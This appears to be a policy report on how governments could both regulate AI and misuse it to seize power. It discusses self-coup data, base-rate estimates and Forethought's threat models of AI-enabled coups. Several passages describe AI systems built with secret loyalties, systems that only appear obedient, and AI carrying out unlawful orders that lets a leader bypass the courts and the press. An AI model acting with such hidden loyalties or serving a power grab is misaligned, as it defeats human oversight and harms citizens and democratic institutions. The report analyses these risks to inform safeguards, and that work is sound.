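# Governments as Regulators of AI and as Possible Perpetrators of AI Power Grabs

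## Why a state able to prevent AI misuse is also able to abuse AI

Governments write the laws meant to limit harm from AI, and their armies, police forces, tax offices and intelligence agencies also buy or build AI systems. A government can therefore protect the public from harmful uses of AI and also put AI to harmful uses itself. Much of the policy discussion is about protecting the public, while a smaller literature covers the chance that people in government will use AI to take or keep power they have no right to.

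Discussions of how governments can protect people from AI usually focus on *misuse*, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause serious harm. What this report calls the misuse picture usually involves three parties. An attacker, such as a terrorist cell, a criminal gang or a hostile foreign service, wants help with a weapon or a break-in. A developer tries to prevent this by checking who its customers are, training its systems to refuse dangerous requests and closing suspicious accounts. The state licenses the companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), monitors what they and their customers do, and punishes offenders.

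Governments have powers to prevent AI misuse that companies lack. A developer can turn a customer away, but it cannot arrest him, search his house or stop a rival from serving him. It can also do little about a person who runs an open-weight model, which anyone with the hardware can run and alter because the developer has published its weights. And a company that screens its customers carefully bears the whole cost, while the public gets most of the benefit. Political economists make the same point about markets. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that only a government can enforce contracts and property rights, because the enforcer must be able to force people to comply. Its author knows of no well-developed market that grew up without a well-developed political system around it. The case for government enforcement is, if anything, stronger for public security, so people who fear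 the state cannot simply hand the job to companies.

In the misuse picture, the attacker has motives, and so does the developer, whose desire for revenue is why somebody must supervise it. Oddly, the state has only a function. *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism* (Weingast, 2007) describes how economists who study federal systems moved away from a similar approach. Older theorists assumed that public decision-makers were benevolent and maximized social welfare, and asked which arrangement of taxes and transfers they should choose. Newer theorists assume that officials have their own goals, shaped by the institutions they work in, and that these goals often diverge from the welfare of citizens. They kept many of the older questions but changed much of the advice. Few people who reason with the misuse picture would say that officials are benevolent, but they leave out the possibility that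 the state itself causes harm.

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that talk of AI falling into the wrong hands hides a second danger, that "good actors" will act badly. By these he means democratic states, which already use AI for surveillance, biometric tracking and military work. His broader thesis, however, is that autonomous AI is slipping out of the control of every state, democratic or authoritarian, so governments lose power by adopting it. If so, a leader who tried to rule through AI might lose the power he meant to seize. Worries about power grabs mostly assume instead that AI systems will generally do what the people in charge of them want. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the danger does not depend even on this assumption, since a leader might attempt a coup with systems that only appear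 obedient.

### Three actors called "the government"

People use "the government" to mean at least three actors. The first is the head of the executive, a president or prime minister, with close staff and political appointees. The second is the agencies (ministries, regulators, police, armed forces and intelligence services), which have their own permanent staff, budgets and secrets. The third is the state as a whole, including the courts and the legislature, whose job is partly to stop presidents and agencies from exceeding their powers.

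The difference matters when someone drafts a law. A voter who trusts the government to regulate AI may be thinking of the whole apparatus, including judges. But a licensing statute names a minister or an agency, and whoever can appoint and dismiss the agency's director gets much of the power. Students of democratic decline have faced the same problem. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) points out that the state actors who might begin such a decline range from monarchs to presidents to military men, and that the general term has little practical meaning until we specify who is doing what.

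A *power grab* is the taking or keeping of political power by illegitimate means, whether all at once or in stages. Legality is a poor test of legitimacy because a leader can do great damage with valid statutes. The clearest case is *executive aggrandizement*, in which an elected executive weakens the courts, the legislature, the press and the opposition step by step, often through formally lawful acts. For example, a law that retires judges early so that the president can replace them is legal, but it may leave nobody able to rule against the president.

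A *self-coup* is faster and more openly unconstitutional than a slow, quasi-legal takeover. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines it as a rapid move by a sitting leader to overthrow his own government and illegitimately keep or extend power. In an ordinary coup, by contrast, other members of the elite suddenly and illegally try to topple the leader. Goldsmith acknowledges that self-coups and slow takeovers overlap, and reports that scholars disagree about where the boundary lies and even about where and when self-coups have occurred.

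*Security-service capture* occurs when a leader or faction gains control of the military, police or intelligence agencies and uses them for its own ends, or when those agencies gain control of the government. The second possibility raises the old question of who guards the guardians. *The 'Second Image' and Contemporary Civil-Military Relations* (Ro, 2025) traces this question to a mismatch between civilian politicians, who have authority because people regard them as legitimate, and soldiers, who have the weapons.

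### An old problem

James Madison described this problem long before AI. In *Federalist 51*, a February 1788 essay defending the proposed US constitution, he wrote that the framers of a government "must first enable the government to control the governed" and then oblige it to control itself. He considered elections the primary control, but thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions". He wanted each department of government to have a will of its own, to have as little say as possible over who sits in the others, and not to depend on them for its pay. He also wanted the people in each department to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. A federation adds another safeguard because the national and state governments watch each other.

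Madison held that each branch of government's means of defence must match the danger of attack, so checks that were adequate before the executive gained a new AI capability may fall short afterwards, even if the checks themselves haven't changed. He also considered protecting minorities by setting up an authority independent of society, as hereditary monarchies do. He thought this a precarious security, because such an authority may side with the majority or turn on everyone. An enforcement agency that used AI to work with almost no human cooperation would be uncomfortably close to such an authority.

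Barry Weingast and his co-authors found the same difficulty in economic life. *Federalism, Chinese Style* (Montinola, Qian and Weingast, 1995) argues that a government that wants markets must be strong enough both to enforce legal rights and to commit itself credibly to honouring them. The Hoover essay says more bluntly that any government able to enforce property rights is also able to abrogate them for its own benefit. Investors will not build a factory if they see nothing to hold the government to its promise not to confiscate it. Montinola and colleagues say that reputation helps but is hardly sufficient. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast, 1995) looks instead to institutions that bind the state, above all federalism, and *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast, 2005) asks why some constitutions give officials a reason to obey the limits written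 in them.

China's economy grew by about 9 percent a year over fifteen years of reform, even though it lacked democracy, independent courts and secure private property. Montinola and colleagues explain this partly by a transfer of economic authority to local governments that Beijing would have found difficult, though not impossible, to reverse. They contrast it with the Soviet Union, where lower governments carried out the centre's decisions and had little power of their own. The important difference was how easily the central government could, on its own, remove the limits on its power. An AI oversight board whose members the president can dismiss at will is closer to the Soviet arrangement.

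Confiscating wealth scares off investors, so a government has at least one selfish reason not to do it. This limits the parallel, because a leader who turns a monitoring system on the opposition may not lose any investment.

Scholars have analyzed the military version of this problem most precisely. According to the *guardianship dilemma*, an army strong enough to protect the state is also strong enough to take it over, while a ruler who keeps the army weak is vulnerable to everyone else. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) models this reasoning and concludes that its usual form is flawed.

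In their model a ruler gives a general some quantity of military resources, *m*. The general has competence *θ*. Life under the present ruler is worth *b* to him, somewhere between 0 and 1, and ruling would be worth 1. He may attempt a coup at a cost *c*, and he succeeds with probability *θm*/(*θm* + 1), the ruler's own defences being fixed at 1. Then an outside threat of size *T* arrives. If the general is still in place he defeats it with probability *θm*/(*θm* + *T*), and if he loses either fight he gets nothing. Setting the value of loyalty against the value of a coup, he stays loyal when

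*θm*/(*θm* + *T*) × [*θm*/(*θm* + 1) − *b*] ≤ *c*.

The size of the threat enters only through the first fraction, and a larger threat makes that fraction smaller. A grave outside threat makes rebelling less attractive because the general would then have to survive the threat himself. For illustration, if *θ* = *m* = 1, *b* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, the general rebels when *T* is below 1 and stays loyal when it is above 1. A ruler who knows how large the threat is can therefore arm the general to match it. If only the general knows, she may arm him against a large threat when he can see that it is small, and he will then use those forces to overthrow her. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of disloyalty rises with uncertainty about threats but not with their severity.

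They write about rulers and generals, so this is only an analogy for AI, with the public and its legislature as the ruler and the executive or a security agency as the general. The reassuring half of the result applies poorly to AI because it depends on the outside enemy being a possible threat to the usurper too, and a gang with an AI-designed pathogen could kill a great many people without threatening whoever holds power. The worrying half applies rather well, since agencies with access to secret intelligence will often know more about AI threats than the legislators who grant them their powers. Paine adds in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can also betray a dictator by declining to defend him against an uprising. This possibility protects the people who rise up, and they could lose that protection if obedient machines replaced the soldiers.

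### The argument, premise by premise

With AI put in, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Defence against AI misuse needs new state powers, for example to license developers, inspect their systems, monitor use and compel companies to act.
2. The law gives these powers to particular office-holders, mostly the head of the executive and the agencies.
3. Some of the powers would help an office-holder to carry out a power grab.
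4. Over the years in which the powers exist, some office-holder may well want to.
5. Courts, legislatures, elections and reluctant officials will not fully offset that help.
6. So those powers raise the risk of a power grab.

Every step before the conclusion is at least partly empirical. Whether defence needs new powers depends on how much damage outsiders can do with AI and how far ordinary criminal law and company screening already restrain them, but also on a value judgement about how much damage a society should tolerate. One can check who receives the powers by reading the statute. It is hard to dispute in general that some leaders will want to abuse them, since Goldsmith verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, and *Incumbent takeovers*, a dataset covering 1918 to 2019, contains 495 takeover events by 279 leaders. However, these are worldwide totals and do not give the odds for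 a settled democracy.

Some powers to prevent AI misuse would help a usurper much more than others, so it makes sense to assess each one separately. A rule that developers must publish their safety tests would give a would-be autocrat almost no help. A live feed of what named citizens ask an AI system would help him a good deal, and so would the authority to cut those citizens off. Treating all regulation alike makes the argument too broad, because it would then count equally against food inspectors.

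The fifth premise, about the checks, is the best one for defenders of the misuse picture to contest. Voters can remove a democratic leader, judges can strike down his orders and a legislature can refuse him money. Nobody has comparable means against a terrorist, and the public has few against a company's chief executive. If somebody must hold dangerous powers, there are good reasons to give them to people whom others can dismiss.

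Historical evidence partly supports this reply. *Democracy in Trouble* compares democracies that survived an anti-democratic incumbent with similar ones that did not. In both groups, the incumbents often attacked the media, civil society and the judiciary, using much the same tactics. Where democracy survived, the leader had made critical errors, such as major policy blunders, and eventually lost his position because of them. Where it broke down, the leader had mostly avoided such errors or softened their effects, often through ethnopopulist appeals. Accountability did work in the surviving cases, but it seems to have depended on the leader's mistakes. Anything that made leaders less prone to blunder, including good strategic advice from an AI system, would weaken it.

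Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion compares a state that has the new powers with an otherwise identical state that lacks them, and in practice other things may differ too. Forethought lists the heads of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A government that cannot inspect a company cannot notice that its chief executive is preparing a coup, so some state powers may lower the total risk while raising the government's share of it. Forethought therefore recommends both more government oversight of frontier developers and limits on the government's own use of AI. Under these limits, military systems would come from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough of them to stage a coup. Forethought also recommends that the legislature, as well as the executive, build up the technical staff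 needed for oversight.

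## Are governments the likeliest perpetrators?

Forethought's list of likely coup leaders includes heads of state, military officials and heads of AI projects, but leaves open which of them is the greatest danger. History offers evidence on the first two, because political scientists have spent decades counting takeovers by sitting leaders and coups by soldiers. Nobody has a comparable count for AI companies, which are too new to have a record.

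### How democracies have ended

Svolik (2014), in *The hunt for stable democracy*, found 90 breakdowns of democracy between 1789 and 2008. Military coups caused 55 of them. Elected leaders caused 27 by undermining democracy from within, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections. Of the remaining eight, six happened during a civil war and two during a popular uprising. Soldiers and elected leaders together account for 82 of the 90, or 91 percent.

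These numbers strongly support the claim that governments are the leading threat if "governments" means everyone who works for the state. They support it less if the word means only the president or prime minister, since soldiers ended twice as many democracies as elected leaders did.

Bermeo reports that successful military coups against democracies had become rare by the early 2000s, with a slight rise since. Executive aggrandizement by elected leaders, meanwhile, became more common after the Cold War. In Turkey, for example, a 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges. Within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

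Scholars' counts of self-coups differ widely. Bermeo counts five in democracies during the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, in an article that Asia Times republished after South Korea's martial law crisis of December 2024, count 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the past decade. Part of the gap arises because Bermeo's count stops in 2013, and the rest probably comes from different definitions. Bermeo counts cases in which a leader suspends the constitution outright, whereas Chin and Wright count any illegal move against other parts of the regime by which a leader tries to stay in office or gain power. Only about one in five of the leaders they count suspended or annulled a constitution. Chin and Wright also conclude that self-coups have been the leading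 cause of democratic breakdown since the Soviet Union fell.

Chin and Wright report that more than four in five self-coup attempts by elected leaders succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coup attempts. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a global registry, supports the second figure. It lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of 54 percent. A president already has the office, the staff and the legal authority to give orders. But presidents presumably also hold back when they expect to lose, so their success rate may partly reflect caution. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, took a greater risk by declaring martial law apparently without the support of his own party's leaders, and all 190 legislators present, including 18 from his party, voted to end it.

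The published totals look wildly inconsistent until one sees what each scholar was counting.

| Source | What counts as an event | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik | Breakdown of a democracy, from any cause | 1789–2008 | 90 |
| Chin and Wright | Self-coup attempt by a democratically elected leader | 1945–2024 | 46 |
| Goldsmith | Self-coup by a sitting leader | 1950–2022 | 147, plus 90 candidates that missed some criterion |
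| *Incumbent takeovers* | Expansion of power by a leader, in a democracy or an autocracy | 1918–2019 | 495, in 132 countries |
| Cline Center | Coup, whether realized, attempted or only planned | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 |

Alexander Baturo and Jakob Tolstrup deliberately included both democracies and autocracies in *Incumbent takeovers*. Leaders in both close parliaments and evade term limits, and a long takeover can move a country from one type to the other, as Hugo Chávez's did in Venezuela. This is a sensible way to study leaders, but because the 495 events include takeovers in autocracies, dividing them by the number of democracies doesn't give the rate of takeovers in democracies.

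### Declines still under way

A slow takeover may not appear in such lists until it is well advanced. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg tries to catch the earlier stages by scoring every country's institutions each year. According to a summary by Democracy Without Borders, the institute's 2026 report lists 44 countries as "autocratizing", or becoming less democratic, up from 42 the year before, and 18 as becoming more democratic. The ten new cases of decline include Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

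The American case matters most because several of the leading AI companies are American. The US score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell 24 percent in one year, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st of 179, according to San Francisco Bay Times' *Democracy Under Trump Administration Is Deteriorating at Unprecedented Rate, New Report Finds* (2026). V-Dem now classes the US as an electoral democracy, a step below a liberal one, and attributes the decline mainly to the rapid concentration of power in the presidency. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) describes this concentration as the fastest executive aggrandizement in modern history but finds American elections largely unaffected "for now".

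V-Dem relies heavily on the judgement of country experts, so if the experts all became gloomier at once, its scores would fall even where institutions had held up. *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that some right-wing critics dismiss V-Dem as "Soros-funded". This is a poor objection, because George Soros's foundation is one funder among many, alongside the World Bank and the European Commission. Stelter also reports that the US still ranks far above most countries on freedom of expression, and a falling score does not by itself mean that a country has stopped being a democracy.

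### A worked example

To turn such counts into a probability, suppose that every democracy has the same yearly chance *r* of a successful takeover by its leader. A democracy gets through one year safely with probability 1 − *r*. If *k* democracies have frontier AI and we watch them for *T* years, there are *kT* chances for something to go wrong, and the probability of at least one takeover is

1 − (1 − *r*)^(*kT*).

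Chin and Wright's figures give a rough value for *r*. A third of 46 is about 15 attempts in the past decade, and if four in five succeeded, that makes 12 takeovers. beSpacific's *Democracy Report 2026*, which reproduces V-Dem's executive summary, gives a total of 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Ten years of 87 democracies is 870 democracy-years, so *r* is 12/870, or about 1.4 percent a year. Over ten years, the formula gives 13 percent for one country and 34 percent for three.

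This figure is crude because the number of democracies changed over the decade, Chin and Wright may not define a democracy as V-Dem does, and the estimate leaves out every leader who took over slowly and legally. It also leaves out China, which has frontier AI but is not a democracy, although Baturo and Tolstrup would count Xi Jinping's growing personal authority as the autocratic equivalent of a leader's takeover of a democracy.

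The larger difficulty is choosing the *reference class*, the group of cases used to calculate the rate. Most of the 87 democracies are not much like the United States or France. Suppose instead that we count only rich, long-standing democracies, and that, in round numbers for illustration, there have been 25 of them for an average of 60 years each, with no successful self-coup. That gives a rate of zero over 1,500 democracy-years, which is too low because an event can be possible without having happened yet.

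Statisticians have two simple ways to estimate the rate of an event that has not yet been observed. The "rule of three" gives an upper limit of 3/*n* after *n* trials without an event. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than about a 5 percent chance of seeing no events. Here the limit is 3/1,500, or 0.2 percent a year. Laplace's rule of succession gives a central estimate by adding one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to the record. That estimate is 1/1,502, or about 0.07 percent a year.

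Another estimate keeps the same countries but counts democratic decline instead. Six of the new cases of decline in V-Dem's latest report were democracies in Europe and North America. Six out of 87 is 6.9 percent in one year, though this measures only how often decline began, and a single year may be unusual.

| Event and reference class | Yearly rate | One country, ten years | Three countries, ten years |
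|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a decline, all democracies, 2025 | 6.9% | 51% | 88% |
| Successful self-coup, all democracies, past decade | 1.4% | 13% | 34% |
| Successful self-coup, rich and old democracies, upper limit | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Successful self-coup, rich and old democracies, Laplace's rule | 0.07% | 0.7% | 2% |

The probability of a successful self-coup in these three countries over the same ten years therefore ranges from 2 to 34 percent, depending on which countries we think resemble them. The formula also treats the countries as independent. If one cause, such as a new AI capability, pushed all three towards a takeover in the same years, the takeovers would cluster. For the same yearly rate, the chance of at least one would then be lower than the table gives, but the chance of several would be higher.

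The bottom rows support the view that established democracies are safe. *Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that electoral democracy is likely to survive in wealthy states, with a few outliers such as Turkey, and that eroding norms and institutional gridlock are troubling but do not mean dictatorship is coming. Chin and Wright also say that self-coups typically do not happen in long-established democracies, which have built up "democratic capital", but they include Donald Trump's efforts to overturn the 2020 US election in their list of self-coup attempts.

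These democracies are both old and rich, but their age is a weaker reason for confidence than it seems. *Which Democracies Will Last?* (Svolik, 2014) used a statistical model to look for an age after which a democracy's risk of breakdown drops sharply and stays low. It found that the yearly risk of a military coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 after about two decades, but it found no such drop for takeovers by elected leaders. With only 27 of these takeovers in the data, the model could have missed a modest drop, so age may still give some protection. Wealth is a better reason for confidence, because the paper also found that both kinds of breakdown are more likely in poor or stagnating economies.

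Even a perfect reference class would consist of cases from a world without advanced AI. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If machines replaced those soldiers, the low historical rate would be a poor guide to future risk. I'd treat the bottom rows as a fair estimate of the risk that settled democracies face today, but not of the risk in a heavily automated state.

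### Company leaders

None of these datasets has a category for the chief executive of a technology company. The nearest precedent is probably the English East India Company, which conquered and governed much of India with its own army, but it is weak evidence about a firm that operates under the laws of a modern democracy.

Company leaders could plausibly have the opportunity to seize power with AI before any president does. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and that outsiders know very little about how companies use their systems internally. They worry that a company could use such systems to speed up its own research, pull far ahead and gather power unnoticed by outsiders until it could disrupt democratic institutions. Forethought thinks that leaders of AI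 projects are the people most likely to build in *secret loyalties*, which make a system work for somebody else while it appears to serve its owner. A government that bought such systems for its army might not discover the secret loyalties in time to prevent a power grab.

Governments lag companies in AI skill, which is a good reason to watch companies too, but it doesn't settle which is more dangerous. A company's chief executive may control the best AI system in the country, but he has no troops and no lawful authority over officials. To seize a state, he would have to corrupt its systems, break into them or build a force in secret. A president already has both troops and authority and lacks only control of the AI, which Forethought thinks heads of state may be able to demand on national security grounds.

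A partnership between a government and an AI company is especially worrying because each has what the other lacks. Suppose a president wants a system that will carry out orders his officials refuse, and a chief executive supplies it in return for contracts and protection from regulators. A scholar who later added this event to a dataset of coups would record it as a self-coup by the president and omit the company's role.

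The two can also overlap. In one of Forethought's fictional scenarios, the head of a US government AI project makes the army's new systems secretly loyal to himself and then deposes the president. He is a government appointee, but he uses a developer's skills and access. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that companies may one day merge with government projects, and say that many of their concerns would remain.

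### Deaths as a measure

People who think governments are the greater danger often point to the number of people each actor has killed. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated in *Death by Government* (1994) that governments murdered about 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, excluding deaths in battle. He later raised his total for the century to about 262 million, mostly because he added the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward and many deaths under colonial rule. Critics have objected that his sources vary greatly in quality, and historians still disagree about which famine deaths were murder. The Global Terrorism Database at the University of Maryland records fewer than 50,000 deaths from terrorism in 2014, the deadliest year in its data. Fifty years at that rate would total at most 2.5 million deaths. Even if Rummel's first total were five times too high, governments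 would still have killed more than ten times as many people.

This large difference is a poor measure of the risk of a power grab. Most of the victims Rummel counted died under regimes that already held power, so the totals mainly reflect what rulers have done once nobody could stop them, and are weak evidence of how often a leader in a democracy reaches that position. Some of the most effective takeovers also kill hardly anyone. Rafael Correa, elected president of Ecuador, persuaded a new constitutional assembly to send the sitting Congress into permanent recess and take over its legislative work. Bermeo notes that 82 percent of voters had endorsed his proposal for the assembly.

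The low death toll from terrorism before AI is also weak evidence against the view, held by people who worry about AI misuse, that AI could let a small group kill on a scale no such group has managed before. The comparison is better evidence about severity, since history gives ample reason to think that mass killing could follow if a leader did escape all control.

### What the record can rank

Svolik's two routes to democratic breakdown call for opposite remedies. He argues that soldiers overthrew democracies when elected governments were too weak to resist organized violence, and that elected leaders did so when they had accumulated enough power to act from within. Someone who fears only the second danger might weaken the executive so much that a private group with powerful AI could seize the state. However, a government can be strong enough to resist private force and still obey its judges,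 so this risk is a reason not to disarm the state but doesn't weaken the case for legal limits on presidents.

The historical data support some rankings of likely perpetrators. People inside the state have caused far more democratic breakdowns than rebels or crowds have, and since the Cold War elected leaders have replaced generals as the main culprits. Among elected leaders, those in poor countries have been more dangerous than those in rich ones.

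No one can calculate from these records whether a president or an AI company is the greater danger. If ten companies have each worked on frontier AI for ten years, that is 100 company-years without a takeover, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 percent a year for each company. This is fifteen times the upper limit for a rich, old democracy, but only because the companies' record is so short. The true figure could be far below 3 percent. Even the upper limit may not hold in future, because nearly all of those years came before any company had a system capable of helping it seize a state.

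## How an elected leader could use AI to weaken the checks on office

An elected leader who wants to escape the checks on the office needs lawyers to draft statutes, tax inspectors to open investigations and police officers to make arrests, and any of them can stall, resign or call a journalist. "AI-Enabled Coups", a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could free a leader from much of this dependence. The extent depends on how capable the AI systems are, whose instructions they follow and who else can use them.

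### Three risk factors

The report assumes AI much more advanced than anything available when it was published in April 2025. These systems would outperform top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, including strategic planning, persuasion, public administration and cyber offence. Forethought estimates that if such systems used computation as efficiently as the human brain, AI companies could run millions or billions of copies by 2030, each working day and night. A president already has clever advisers, but far fewer of them, and they can quit.

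One risk factor is *singular loyalty*, where an AI workforce obeys one person or small group above the law and the institution. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because government systems will attract scrutiny and pressure to follow the law. But a head of state has the authority to ask for obedience, and an ordinary reason to want it even without a plan to seize power. A safe rule is also hard to write. Engineers who tell a system to obey both the law and the president must decide what it does when the two conflict, and in a constitutional crisis officials disagree about what the law is.

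Another is *exclusive access*, when only a few people can use capabilities that nobody else can match. Rising costs may leave only a handful of developers at the frontier, and a developer whose AI can do AI research may get further ahead of the rest. Access may also narrow within each developer. Companies will restrict their most dangerous systems to keep them from terrorists and thieves, but a chief executive or head of state may be able to demand an exemption. The restrictions protect the public from outsiders but also leave fewer people able to resist an insider.

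The report's remaining risk factor, secret loyalty, matters less here. On episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Davidson explains that a president can insist that government systems ought to be loyal to him, and so avoid the technical difficulty of hiding their loyalty.

The factors reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist could ask it how to get obedient systems into the ministries, and whether those already there were obedient enough to rely on. Davidson thinks singular loyalty could be enough for a takeover without exclusive access, at least if the obedient systems included military robots. He finds it "a lot less clear" whether exclusive access would be enough without singular loyalty.

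Forethought also expects AI to make ordinary democratic backsliding more likely. Job losses and disputes over AI could cause the kind of turmoil in which democracies tend to weaken. A government that relied mainly on taxes from AI companies might also care less about its citizens' prosperity, as governments that rely on oil revenue often do. The second argument is weaker because it requires AI companies to supply a very large share of public revenue.

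### Presidential control of the bureaucracy

A leader's most immediate obstacle is often the staff of his own government. In the United States, supporters of the *unitary executive theory* hold that the Constitution gives the executive power to "a President", who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The main legal dispute has been whether the president may dismiss the heads of independent agencies, and the Supreme Court has moved towards the theory, notably in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limit on presidential control was always practical, because no president can supervise nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies.

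Even a diligent president has attention for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department, describes how AI could remove that limit. Engineers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict his preferences. Agencies would then check every memo and draft rule against the model, and the president would occasionally review a sample of its answers. The model could predict his opinion on matters as specific as wetlands permits and the labelling of organic food.

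Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a recorded conversation with Rozenshtein, calls such a system a presidential "oracle". Whoever chose its training data could pass off their own preferences as the president's, so power might go to a few aides and engineers rather than to the president. DiNapoli (2026), responding to Rozenshtein in Lawfare, adds that a model centred on the Oval Office could reshape government records as well as decisions.

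A small precedent came in early 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees asking them to accept new conditions or resign, and its Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort the replies. Meta could not have refused this use, because Llama 2 is an open-weight model. The department later used AI to judge whether employees' work was critical, based on their accounts of their week. Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could search every email and memo for dissent.

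Tighter control of the bureaucracy isn't a power grab in itself. Voters elect a president partly to change what the agencies do, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, acknowledge that helping him do so has real benefits. They worry that government AI may carry out unlawful orders as readily as lawful ones, though they say AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that by April 2026 the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI, 1,818 of them in operation or being tested. Those totals show rapid adoption, but not how many of the systems affect anyone's ability to say no to the president.

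### From the courts to the ballot box

A leader who wants to get past the **courts** can replace the judges, act before they rule or ignore their rulings. Replacing judges usually takes votes in the legislature, and AI offers little help there beyond better drafting and a more thorough search for loopholes. It would help more with acting before the judges rule. Suppose an agency wants to cancel 50,000 residence permits. The clerical work takes weeks, which gives a lawyer time to find a client and a judge time to issue an injunction. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI could act faster than courts can intervene. The people affected would then have to sue afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government. The plan still fails if the judge orders the agency to restore the permits and the agency complies, so O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design government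 AI to obey court orders automatically.

In the **legislature**, a leader needs either a majority or members who know too little to stop him. Legislators often learn of abuses from insiders, as they did with the Pentagon Papers and Abu Ghraib, but an AI system will not leak unless somebody designs it to. Abuses are even harder to discover in national security work. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's phrase "double black box" for an AI system whose decisions nobody can fully explain, inside an agency that may lawfully keep them secret. A leader could also use AI to work out which members might defect and what each of them wants, which party whips now do by knowing the members personally. Legislators can still stop a leader by voting, as South Korea's did in 2024 when enough of them reached the chamber to end martial law.

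The **press** is difficult to silence in a country with thousands of outlets, but a leader might drown it out, which used to take many writers. According to Rozenshtein, leaked documents describe a system from the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies, and China has used it against protest in Hong Kong and to influence elections in Taiwan. An American president would face few legal limits on doing something similar at home, since the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech and the courts have not limited its volume.

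It is uncertain how well such messages would work. Davidson recalls an experiment in which AI posted arguments on a Reddit debating forum and ranked near the top 1 percent of human commenters for persuasiveness. He was speaking from memory, and his interviewer understood that the researchers would not publish the study. Voters may also be harder to persuade than the forum's users, who had invited others to change their minds, because most voters already have firm views about their president. Rozenshtein also imagines the White House persuading social media companies to bury news of congressional hearings. That would be legally riskier than publishing its own messages, because the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech.

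To weaken the **opposition**, a leader can search for offences and prosecute selectively. Richard Nixon's White House drew up a list of enemies, and Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts that the heads of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to base audits on it, although neither had legal protection against dismissal. The quantity of work was another obstacle, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that checking one person's affairs under one body of law, such as tax or campaign finance, has a 5 percent chance of turning up a breach. If the checks are independent, the chance of finding at least one breach across 20 bodies of law is

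1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

For 200 opponents, this means 4,000 checks. At two weeks per check, human investigators would need about 160 years of working time and would find something against roughly 128 of the opponents. AI that did each check in minutes would make the search easy.

Rozenshtein worries about *perfect enforcement*, in which the state detects and punishes every violation. Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that officials would overlook most minor offences, so punishing all of them would be far more severe than Congress intended. An ambitious leader has good reason to avoid perfect enforcement, because it would also punish his supporters. He would do better to detect everyone's violations and pursue only his opponents'. American law makes this easier, because courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision *not* to enforce. He would still need judges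 and juries to convict anybody, but an audit or a licence review can ruin a small newspaper without a trial.

AI would probably help a leader least with elections, as long as people run them. His campaign could use it to find persuadable voters, but so could his opponent's. Interfering with the count is harder, because in many countries thousands of local officials handle the ballots while party observers watch them. In the United States these officials work for state and local governments, so a president cannot replace them with software. Forethought considers obedient AI especially dangerous in bodies meant to check the executive, and gives electoral commissions as an example.

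### Evidence from systems already in use

None of the systems that governments have so far used for political control needed superhuman AI. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six of them in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, drawing on audits, procurement notices, leaked material and investigative journalism. They traced each system through ten stages, from the original idea through testing and launch to its present state. At each stage they looked for features that supported any of six authoritarian practices: the executive's monopoly of force, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist only for show, control of information, repression before any offence, and the exclusion of particular groups.

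| System | Place and purpose | What Sania and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Cameras in over 6,000 cities; police gave vague reasons for searches, which made audits ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Used by 13 police forces; operators had wide discretion and procedures varied |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | More likely to flag non-Dutch citizens wrongly; the city abandoned it |
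| Lavender | Israel, choosing military targets in Gaza | A 10 percent error rate; analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, policing | Combined medical, biometric, location and other records on Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying metro fares by face | Identified 141 people whom police had detained over protests by 2022 |

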